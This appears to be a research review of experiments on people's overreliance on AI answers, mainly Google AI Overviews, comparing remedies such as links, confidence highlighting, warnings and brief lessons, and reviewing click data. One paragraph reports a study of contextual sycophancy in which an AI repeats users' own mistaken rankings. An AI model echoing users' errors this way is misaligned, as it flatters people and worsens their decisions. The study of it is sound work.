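People rarely notice when an AI answer is wrong, so researchers have tried to help them with links to sources, colours that mark doubtful figures, warnings, hedged wording and short lessons. A good remedy leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones, in line with Microsoft's guidance on generative AI (2024).

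It is easy to neglect the right answers, but they matter a lot when an AI is usually right. Suppose 90 of an AI's 100 answers are right, and a warning makes people reject one answer in ten at random. They then reject nine right answers and one wrong one. In general:

- change in accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × change in accuracy on those) + (share that are wrong × change in accuracy on those)

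Few of the experiments measured changes in both users' accuracy and their confidence. Two remedies from earlier sections, paying people for accuracy and adding a copilot that questions them, protected against overreliance at most partly.

### Links and trust

Li and Aral published their plan in advance and recruited a sample that matched US adults on age, gender and ethnicity. In spring 2024, participants rated nine answers from the test version of Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. Some saw the plain AI answer, while others saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result, or as an AI answer with links, coloured highlighting or an introduction to how AI search works.

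| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust (1–7) | Willingness to share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) | +0.14 (0.09 to 0.20) |
| With links | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| With coloured highlighting | −0.16 (−0.20 to −0.12) | −0.18 (−0.24 to −0.12) |
| With an introduction to AI search | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |

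These 95% intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats nine ratings from one person as ratings from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a check that avoids this problem, in which they repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments at random and counted how often this produced a difference as large as the real one. On this check, the lower trust in AI search could easily be due to chance (p = .27), although people were still less willing to share its answers (p = .02). The effect of links on trust was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = .03), but it was small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

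Li and Aral found that one bad link reduced trust little, if at all. On seven of the nine topics, they randomly replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust fell by 0.02 points (interval −0.05 to 0.01). Any other links on the page stayed the same, so this doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose sources were all invented.

Stronger evidence is that links also raised trust in an answer Google itself got wrong. The answer, about fighting inflation, included ways to fight deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Across all the topics, links raised trust more among people without a college degree.

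Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, but not whether participants reached correct answers. Most of the questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, have no agreed answer to score against. Rating an answer with links slightly higher may be reasonable if linked answers are usually better. The result is worrying mainly because participants rated answers nearly as highly when the links were useless.

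AI answers also don't always include links. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found references in 92% of Google's AI answers to ordinary queries in 2025, but in only 50% of its answers about Covid.

### Links, explanations and accuracy

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, measured users' accuracy. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a reply from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers told them not to do their own searches and didn't tell them whether their answers were correct.

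| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes per question, AI right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
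| Minutes per question, AI wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Overall accuracy, AI right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Projected accuracy, AI right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Links made people about 8 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers (95% interval roughly 3 to 13), averaged over replies with and without explanations. Links also made people about 4 points more likely to accept right answers, though that could be due to chance (−1 to 9). Even with links, people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

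Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by about 9 points (interval 4 to 14) and of wrong answers by about 7 points (2 to 11). AI summaries usually explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison for them is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points, though the interval just includes zero.

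Whether to drop the explanation depends on how reliable the AI is. Users were most accurate with links alone when the AI was wrong, and with links plus an explanation when it was right. By the formula above, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people would treat a better AI the same way, which they might not.

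#### What links did to confidence

When the AI was wrong, links and explanations each raised confidence by about half a point on a 1-to-7 scale. With links alone, accuracy also rose, so the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. With an explanation alone, accuracy fell slightly and the gap grew by about 14 percentage points if 1 means 0% sure and 7 means 100%, or by about 9 if 1 means 50% sure.

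Participants' confidence also matched the AI's accuracy slightly better when its answers included both links and an explanation. With neither, participants were more confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right, probably because Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With both, participants were more confident when the AI was right, but only by 0.22 points.

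#### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no links. Opening a link was associated with spending about a minute longer on the question. As in Bink and colleagues' experiment, people chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect existing differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

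People who opened a link still got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong, even though the linked pages were real and relevant and most of the information on them was accurate. People may have skimmed the page, or the page may not have answered the question quickly. Links on real results pages are less certain to help, since cited pages sometimes don't support the summary.

#### Answers that contradict themselves

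Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

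### Search results beside the answer

A page could also show ordinary search results next to the AI's answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 US adults, who rated nine AI answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three were right, three had a small error and three had a large one. The small-error answer about swallowed gum, for example, said that gum often blocks the intestines, while the large-error answer said that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

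One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search, using a query that the researchers had already typed in or their own version of it.

| | Answer only | With three results | With own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy, right answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Rated accuracy, small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
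| Rated accuracy, large error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in the rating, right answer | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence in the rating, small error | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence in the rating, large error | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

The three results lowered belief in wrong answers and barely changed belief in right ones. Searching lowered belief in wrong answers by a similar amount and raised belief in right ones. These effects are among the better ones for any remedy, and they suggest a list of links beside an AI answer is useful if people read it. But people still rated answers with a small error at about 3.4, closer to accurate than inaccurate.

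Searching for themselves also made people more confident. The effect was clear for right answers, but for wrong answers, the increases over the group with no results could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because these people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Conditions in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were favourable. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, unlike those for the treatment questions in Bink and colleagues' study. Nahar and colleagues also asked people to judge accuracy and made one group search, whereas someone using a search engine usually just wants an answer. People who saw search results rated the AI lower (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55), which may make companies less keen to add search results.

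### Highlighting doubtful figures

Spatharioti and colleagues followed their car experiment with one on confidence highlighting. They asked 120 Americans to compare three pairs of SUVs using a search tool built on GPT-3, an even older model than the one in their first experiment. The same query returned the same text for everyone, but the highlighting differed by group. One group saw no highlighting, one saw doubtful measurements in red and the rest in green, and one saw only the red highlighting.

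A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as "47". Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives "47" a probability of 30%, the other 70% is spread over other tokens. The researchers coloured a measurement red if the probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. For a figure such as 47.2, they used only the probability of the token before the decimal point.

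The first two comparisons were easy, and accuracy was high in all three groups. On the third, which again involved the Toyota 4Runner, 26% of people shown plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those shown red and green highlighting and 53% of those shown red only. The differences from plain text are 32 percentage points (95% interval about 11 to 53) and 27 points (about 5 to 49), so highlighting clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

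Confidence highlighting helped by making people ask follow-up questions. With plain text, 19 people began by putting the whole comparison into one query, and at most two of them asked a useful follow-up on each of the last two tasks. All 19 were right on the second task and wrong on the third, which was the misleading one. With highlighting, five of the 24 people who began this way followed up on the second task, and 15 of 31 did on the third. The other 16 saw the first reply to the third task and asked nothing more.

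#### Why the colours matched the errors

The researchers arranged for the colours to be informative. For the first two tasks, they put the true measurements in the model's hidden instructions, so it could copy them with high probability. They left the measurements out for the first query of the third task, so the model had to rely on its training and often gave a wrong figure, to which it assigned a low probability. They restored the measurements for any later query, so a person who noticed the red and asked again would usually get the right figure.

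Confidence highlighting might not mark a real error in red, because a token's probability shows how likely the model was to produce that token, not whether the statement is true. If many web pages repeat a mistake, a model may repeat it with high probability. An AI search tool that copies a wrong figure from a retrieved page would probably also give it a high probability, as GPT-3 did with the correct figures it copied from its instructions. Highlighting these errors in green could make people more confident in them.

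If only half of the errors were marked in red, and people treated the other half as they treated plain text, accuracy on misleading tasks would be about 42%, midway between 26% with plain text and 58% with errors marked in red. The experiment doesn't show how people would react if many right answers were also marked in red. They might waste time checking them, or learn to ignore the colour.

On the third task, people made an average of 2.2 queries with plain text, 3.0 with red highlighting only and 3.6 with red and green, and both highlighted groups took longer to decide. The group with red and green was also slightly slower on the easy tasks. Highlighting therefore slowed people somewhat, although Aral and colleagues recommend it to search companies as a way to reduce overreliance without sacrificing speed. The delay may be worthwhile, because the extra queries are how people avoided the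 error.

#### Highlighting and trust

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, which would make it a poor remedy. Their figures don't quite support this, because no group saw green highlighting alone. For each question, people in the highlighting group were randomly shown either orange for doubtful statements or both orange and green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If each version appeared about half the time, the average fall of 0.16 points works out at about 0.33 for orange alone and almost nothing for both colours.

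Li and Aral also used the colours differently, marking a statement green if it had a valid reference and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Lower trust in an answer with orange marks could be the right response. But people in this experiment had no question to answer and no links to check, and they spent about 5 seconds less on each page with highlighting. In the car experiment, people had a choice to make and could query the tool again.

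*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured how often people followed wrong AI advice and how often they rejected correct advice. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, highlighting uncertain text made people better at keeping to their own judgment when the AI was wrong. They also seemed to follow the AI less when it was right, although that decrease could be due to chance. Leaving people to work out the answer from the AI's advice had similar effects. On numerical estimation tasks, no remedy clearly improved reliance overall, and highlighting made people reluctant to adopt the AI's figure fully.

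### Warnings and hedged wording

A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is the easiest remedy to add. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on such remedies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, by Kıyak and colleagues, the ChatGPT warning did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, advice about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

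By contrast, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that, on the LSAT questions, a fixed disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved reliance overall, by reducing both overreliance and underreliance. It didn't do so on the estimation tasks, possibly because a careful person can work through a logic question unaided, whereas someone who doubts an estimate may have nothing better to replace it with. Nahar and colleagues also cite their own 2024 experiment, in which warnings helped people tell false AI answers from true ones.

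In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce participants' trust or how correct they thought the information was. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Others seemed to treat a warning at the top of the page as routine background text.

Google's own description of AI search had a similarly weak effect in Li and Aral's experiment. The text listed limitations, including misidentifying facts, but weakened this warning with the claim that the system could reduce errors by drawing on high-quality web results. It didn't change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

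Hedged wording expresses doubt within the answer itself. The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions also compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") with impersonal ones. Spatharioti and colleagues summarise the result by saying that hedging reduced overreliance, but that the effect depended on the exact wording. Hedges, like red marks, help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which matching the wording of an AI's explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

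More specific warnings seem promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, also in the review, people who received descriptions of where an AI tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For the car tool, such a warning might have said that it often confuses the figures for cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. A search company would have to know about such a weakness before it could warn people.

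### Teaching people what to ask

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested brief lessons on asking ChatGPT health questions. They analysed data from 592 Australian adults, recruited in late 2024, who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. A third watched an animation, a third saw images with similar content and the rest saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT for help in seven situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

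| | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The higher-risk questions were requests for advice about a specific treatment, an interpretation of a blood test result, or a view on whether symptoms needed a doctor's attention. The animation lowered people's intentions to ask these questions by 0.70 points (95% interval about 0.5 to 0.9), and the images by 0.43 (about 0.2 to 0.6). Neither changed intentions to ask lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures. People had therefore learned to tell the two types of question apart, which is better than a general loss of trust.

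This does not yet show that people accept fewer wrong answers. The researchers measured intentions just after the lesson, when people knew which questions it had advised against, and did not show them any answers to accept or reject. Not asking ChatGPT a question also helps only if the person finds a better answer elsewhere. The lesson described ChatGPT as it was in late 2023 and early 2024, so some of its warnings may now steer people away from answers that are usually right.

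The lesson applies even less directly to search, where people may get an AI Overview without asking for one. They would need to know how to judge or ignore it.

Other evidence on training is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper, co-authored by Aru, which reported that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Students who learn to use a tool more thoughtfully may still miss its errors.

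In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that when people included their own mistaken rankings in a conversation, the AI tended to repeat the mistakes, which made its advice and their final answers worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced direct copying of the wrong rankings but did not stop errors from carrying over. The researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

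### The remedies compared

Changes are relative to the same experiment without the remedy. Ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

| Remedy and study | Outcome measured | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links: Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Acceptance of AI answers | 8 points lower (3 to 13) | 4 points higher (−1 to 9) | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
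| Explanations: Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Acceptance of AI answers | 7 points higher (2 to 11) | 9 points higher (4 to 14) | 2 to 10 seconds per question |
| Links: Li and Aral | Trust (1–7), not accuracy | Not separated; one bad link made almost no difference | Not separated; trust 0.09 higher overall | 6 seconds per page |
| Three search results: Nahar and colleagues | Rated accuracy (1–5) | 0.29 lower for small errors, 0.36 for large | No clear change (0.01 higher) | Not reported |
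| Own search: Nahar and colleagues | Rated accuracy (1–5) | 0.24 lower for small errors, 0.38 for large | 0.18 higher | Not reported |
| Red and green highlighting: Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing the right car | Accuracy 32 points higher (11 to 53) | No clear change | Slower; 1.4 extra queries on the misleading task |
| Red highlighting only: Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing the right car | Accuracy 27 points higher (5 to 49) | No clear change | Slower on the misleading task; 0.8 extra queries |
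| Orange highlighting, with or without green: Li and Aral | Trust (1–7), not accuracy | Not separated | Not separated; trust 0.16 lower overall | None; 5 seconds less per page |
| Highlighting, LSAT questions: *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Reliance on AI advice | Less overreliance | Possibly more underreliance | Not reported |
| Disclaimer, LSAT questions: *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Reliance on AI advice | Less overreliance | Less underreliance | Not reported |
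| Animation about ChatGPT: Ayre and colleagues | Intention to ask health questions (1–5) | Not measured; intention to ask higher-risk questions 0.70 lower | Not measured; no change for lower-risk questions | Time to watch it |

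## What people do with AI summaries in everyday searches

In the experiments so far, participants answered questions that researchers had chosen, often on pages that researchers had built, whereas ordinary searchers choose their own questions and stop when they like. To study ordinary searches, researchers have recorded people's browsing, altered the results pages they see at home and asked about their habits. This work shows fairly well how often people go on to other pages after seeing an AI summary, but not whether they end up with the right answer.

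### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US adults through Prolific in January 2026. All used Google as their main search engine and desktop Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks, and earned a bonus for keeping it for two weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, the extension left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. For the other 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool.

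Hardly anyone noticed the missing overviews. In a survey at the end, over 95% of people in the first two groups said they had seen no change or weren't sure. According to Sen, only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). People in the group without overviews therefore had little reason to search differently, apart from the missing overviews themselves.

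The main comparison covers only the searches for which Google supplied an overview, about 41% of the 68,089 searches in those two groups. The first two rows of the table come from the June 2026 version of the paper, as described by the trade publication PPC Land. The other rows come from the April draft.

| | Group that saw overviews | Group with overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
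| Searches with no click to a website | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, no overview supplied by Google | 0.63 | 0.66 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8%. They increased the share of searches that ended without such a click by 34.5%, or about 19 percentage points. More than half of the searches ended this way even when the overviews were hidden, so about three quarters of those that did so when overviews were shown would probably have done so anyway.

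The last row of the table checks the method using searches where Google supplied no overview. The extension had nothing to remove from these searches, and the two groups clicked about equally often. The researchers also swapped the groups after the two weeks. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen says that people again clicked more when the extension hid the overviews.

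The overview sat at the top of the page more than 87% of the time, and the loss of clicks was concentrated in those searches. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Where the overview appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. But Google decides where to put each overview, so the searches with a lower one may have been different kinds of searches. Xu, Dash and colleagues randomised the position of their mock summaries, and moving them to the middle of the page reduced the effect on attitudes but did not eliminate it.

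The type of search also seemed to matter. In searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, people made 0.26 more clicks per search when the overview was hidden. The effects on searches for a particular website or for something to buy could be due to chance, though there were fewer of these searches.

#### Number of searches and satisfaction

People who saw overviews did an average of 98 searches in the two weeks, and people without them did about 5 fewer. The 95% interval for this difference is from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so the experiment showed no clear effect, but a fairly large one is still possible.

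Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5. The differences between the groups were close to zero and precisely estimated. Agarwal suggests in the interview with Seufert that people read whatever is at the top of the page, so they don't click if an overview answers their question but are just as happy to open a link if there is no overview. Agarwal also points out that people gave only one rating, after two weeks, and may have forgotten small savings in effort by then.

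Radsch, a critic of Google who discussed the paper at a seminar, concludes that users gain nothing measurable from AI Overviews. That fits the satisfaction ratings, but satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, since someone who regularly accepted wrong answers without noticing could still give Google 4 out of 5. In the 2026 experiment by Bink and colleagues, people shown a wrong overview were about as confident as people shown plain links.

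#### AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, usually by installing another extension that restored the plain links. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the groups were no longer comparable.

The people who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the ordinary Google group. They also rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower. The average rating would probably have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

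### Browsing records from a national panel

Pew Research Center's earlier study, *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), reported on the March 2025 browsing of 900 adults, a sample chosen to resemble the US population. The July 2026 conference paper by Chapekis and colleagues analyses the same browsing data, so its agreement with the Pew study isn't independent confirmation of the result.

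| Next action after visiting a results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Whether or not there was an overview, people most often searched again, went to another part of Google or left without using any of the links. About two thirds of all searches ended in one of these ways.

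The researchers had to infer some of this. They reran the searches in April to see which produced an overview, so they probably misclassified some pages, which would tend to make pages with and without overviews look more alike than they were. They counted a click when the next address in someone's browsing record matched a link on the page. They counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so glancing at an email could count as ending a session.

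A larger problem is that Google shows overviews for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may need only a date, and so may not click a result even without an overview. The 2026 paper uses a statistical model that adjusts for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. After adjustment, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high with an overview (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.46 to 0.56, for the simplest queries).

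The adjusted results for ending a session varied more by query type. An overview was associated with about 60% higher odds of ending the session for simple queries that didn't begin with a question word, but only about 20% higher odds for those that did. People who ask a question are more likely to stop after one results page anyway, so the overview may have made less difference to them.

The relative fall in clicks in Pew's data (from 15% to 8%) is close to the 40% fall in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which is reassuring because only the experiment was randomised. The absolute rates are much lower in Pew's data, probably partly because Pew looked only at the next step after each visit to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted all the clicks from a search. Agarwal and Sen also chose people who used their desktop computers a lot.

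The two studies also roughly agree on how often people follow the overview's citations. In Pew's data, people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%, so about one click in nine went to a cited source. Agarwal and Sen report that citations received about 8% of clicks in the experiment, which works out at about three clicks per 100 searches with an overview. The experiment's 8% is a share of clicks and Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so they aren't directly comparable, though Sen describes the 8% as higher than Pew's figure.

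### Google's reply

Google rejected Pew's findings. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and that Google had not seen significant drops in overall web traffic.

Google's head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people don't quickly return. Reid accepted that people may not click when they want a quick answer. In a later interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, sees a fact and goes straight back.

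Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews mainly remove bounces, in which case people without overviews should bounce more often. People with and without overviews were about equally likely to press the back button or to leave a page within ten seconds without doing anything on it, and they spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened. Sen acknowledges that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, or may see differences in its much larger dataset.

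Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall if people search more. In the April draft, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with ordinary Google and 0.64 with overviews hidden, across all searches. Searches would have to rise by about 23% to make up the difference. Agarwal and Sen found no clear rise over two weeks, but their interval includes one of that size. Google's total also reflects user growth and other changes over a year.

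More recent figures from Google don't settle the matter. In July 2026, Nick Fox, a senior executive there, said AI features in search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week", as PPC Land reports, but he didn't say how many searches those clicks came from. In December, Google began showing website owners their clicks from AI features. It said half of the sites that appeared in these features daily had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data*, found that most of the websites he checked did not, and notes that the figures can't show how many visits AI has displaced. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, describes an early check of ten sites that found a similarly low rate.

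The dispute is mostly about the value of a click to a website, which differs from its value to the searcher. If someone opens a health agency's page, confirms a dose and leaves after eight seconds, the click is low-quality by Google's definition. But that kind of visit would let the searcher catch a wrong AI summary.

### What people say they do

In Pew Research Center's August 2025 survey, 20% of people who had seen AI summaries found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful and 28% not very or not at all useful. Forty-six percent had little or no trust in them. In February 2026, 30% of US adults told Pew that they didn't read the summaries.

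Many people also say they check AI answers. EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* cites a survey by the marketing firm Fractl in which 49% of US adults said they still checked traditional links when using AI search tools. According to figures from the market-research firm GWI, reported in Jarboe's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (2026), 50% of daily AI Overview users click on the sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. Both surveys are commercial and provide weaker evidence than Pew's.

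The 50% figure is a share of people, while the 1% in Pew's browsing data is a share of visits, so the two are compatible. Panellists who got any AI Overviews in March 2025 averaged about 24 searches that produced one. At one click per 100 visits, a typical person would click a cited source about once every three or four months. That person could truthfully say that they click on sources, even though they check almost no overviews against them.

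How much people say they trust AI doesn't predict their behaviour very well. Agarwal and Sen asked people before the experiment how far they trusted AI-generated information. Hiding the AI overviews increased clicks by 0.19 per search (95% interval about 0.11 to 0.27) among those who rated their trust below 4 out of 5, and by about 0.27 among those with higher trust. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. So people with less trust in AI also clicked much less when an overview was shown.

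Comfort with AI tools and age were better predictors of the increase in clicks. Clicks rose by about 0.28 per search for people who were comfortable using AI to find information and 0.15 for the rest. They rose by about 0.32 for people over 37 and 0.18 for younger people. In Pew's survey, older adults were less likely to say they read AI summaries, yet in this experiment the summaries replaced more of the older group's clicks. The comparison is loose because the experiment's older group included many people in their forties.

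#### Thinking aloud about health searches

Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people search for health information in the summer and autumn of 2024 for *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (2025). Each person looked up whether the herb St John's wort is effective for depression, then researched a question of their own, such as whether to take statins or how to treat a jellyfish sting. They used Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and described what they were doing as they searched.

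About a third of the participants commented on AI Overviews, and five said they skipped them. Nobody reported stopping at the overview. One person explained, "I feel like I read it, but then I go down to the results". Another scrolled past because Google's AI had once advised people to eat rocks. Participants complained most often about missing or poor sources. Some found the overviews too short or too confident.

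These people sound far more careful than those in the browsing records, probably partly because of how the study was done. A researcher sat beside them and asked why they trusted what they read, which would make most people look further. The researchers recruited acquaintances and other loose connections, and about three quarters had a degree. AI Overviews had only just appeared, and everyone was searching about health. Participants said they checked more when a health problem was serious, so they may have been less careful with other questions. The researchers didn't record the screens, so they relied on what people told them.

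Unlike click data, the interviews show how people decide whether to believe an AI answer. About half of the participants mentioned trusting information that matched what they had already seen or heard. That works if the earlier information was right. But in the laboratory experiments, many people started with a wrong answer to the questions about traction and antioxidants, and a wrong AI Overview would have seemed to confirm it.

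Fifteen of the 27 participants used information from AI tools to guide further searching, even though some of them were sceptical of it. This can be a sensible way to use an unreliable source, as long as people actually do the further searching.

### What a missing click can mean

It is tempting to read the fall in clicks as a measure of overreliance. The same missing click can have at least three explanations:

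- The overview was right and answered the question, so the person had no need to go further.
- The person compared the overview with the extracts below it and found that they agreed.
- The overview was wrong and the person accepted it without checking.

Only the last of these explanations can count as overreliance, and only if the person could otherwise have done better. None of the researchers scored people's answers, so their data can't show how common each one is.

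Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches people made with and without overviews. This is weak evidence that overviews don't often leave people with obviously bad answers, since people would probably search again if they did. But errors that people don't notice wouldn't lead to another search, and those errors matter most for overreliance.

Scrolling data could help test the second explanation. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded how far people scrolled, but the April draft doesn't include an analysis of this data, which is planned for a later version. People who never scrolled below the overview probably didn't read the extracts, while those who did may have read them or just scrolled past.

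A click doesn't prove that someone checked the AI overview's answer. People also open pages to buy things, to read more about a subject or because a headline looks interesting. Even a cited page may contain the same mistake as the overview. In the 2026 experiment by Bink and colleagues, 38% of people who opened a result after seeing a wrong overview still gave the wrong answer.

Skipping an overview is underreliance when the overview is right and the person relies on a poor website instead. The five people in the think-aloud study who skipped the overviews avoided any errors in them but also missed any correct answers.

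In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI overviews prevented a website visit in about 19 of every 100 searches where they appeared. If, for illustration, 10% of overviews were wrong and the errors were spread evenly across these searches, about two in 100 would have both a wrong overview and a lost visit. A visit would have corrected only some of those errors.

The total amount of overreliance could be higher or lower than this. Some people would have found the right answer in an extract without opening a website, and others may open a page and still believe the overview. Errors could also be more common in the searches where people stop clicking. The click data don't measure any of these effects.

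### A field experiment that would score answers

Before running the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen registered plans to measure clicks, scrolling, time and people's opinions of their searches, but not whether people found correct answers. Researchers could use a similar extension to measure accuracy and confidence.

The extension would again hide AI Overviews from a random half of the participants. It would save every overview Google supplied, including the hidden ones. After a small random sample of factual searches, it would ask people what answer they had reached, with "I don't know" as an option, and how sure they were, from 0 to 100%. Experts who didn't know which group each person was in would then mark the answer and, separately, the saved overview as right or wrong.

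Researchers could then compare the accuracy of people who saw the overview with that of people who didn't. The difference would measure the average harm from errors in searches where the overview was wrong, and the average benefit in searches where it was right. The confidence ratings would show whether people who saw a wrong overview were less sure of their answers, and whether overviews widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

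Asking people about their answers could make them search more carefully. To limit this, the extension should ask rarely and only after the person has finished searching. Comparing these participants with a group that is never asked would show whether the questions change how often people click. Many everyday searches have no answer that an expert could grade, so participants might also need to look up a few assigned questions on their own computers. For health questions, the researchers should tell people the correct answer as soon as they have responded.

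This experiment would need more data than one about clicks. Agarwal and Sen calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points in clicks. To measure harm to accuracy, researchers could use only the searches with a wrong overview. If people were right 60% of the time without a wrong overview and 50% with one, researchers would need about 385 of those searches per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

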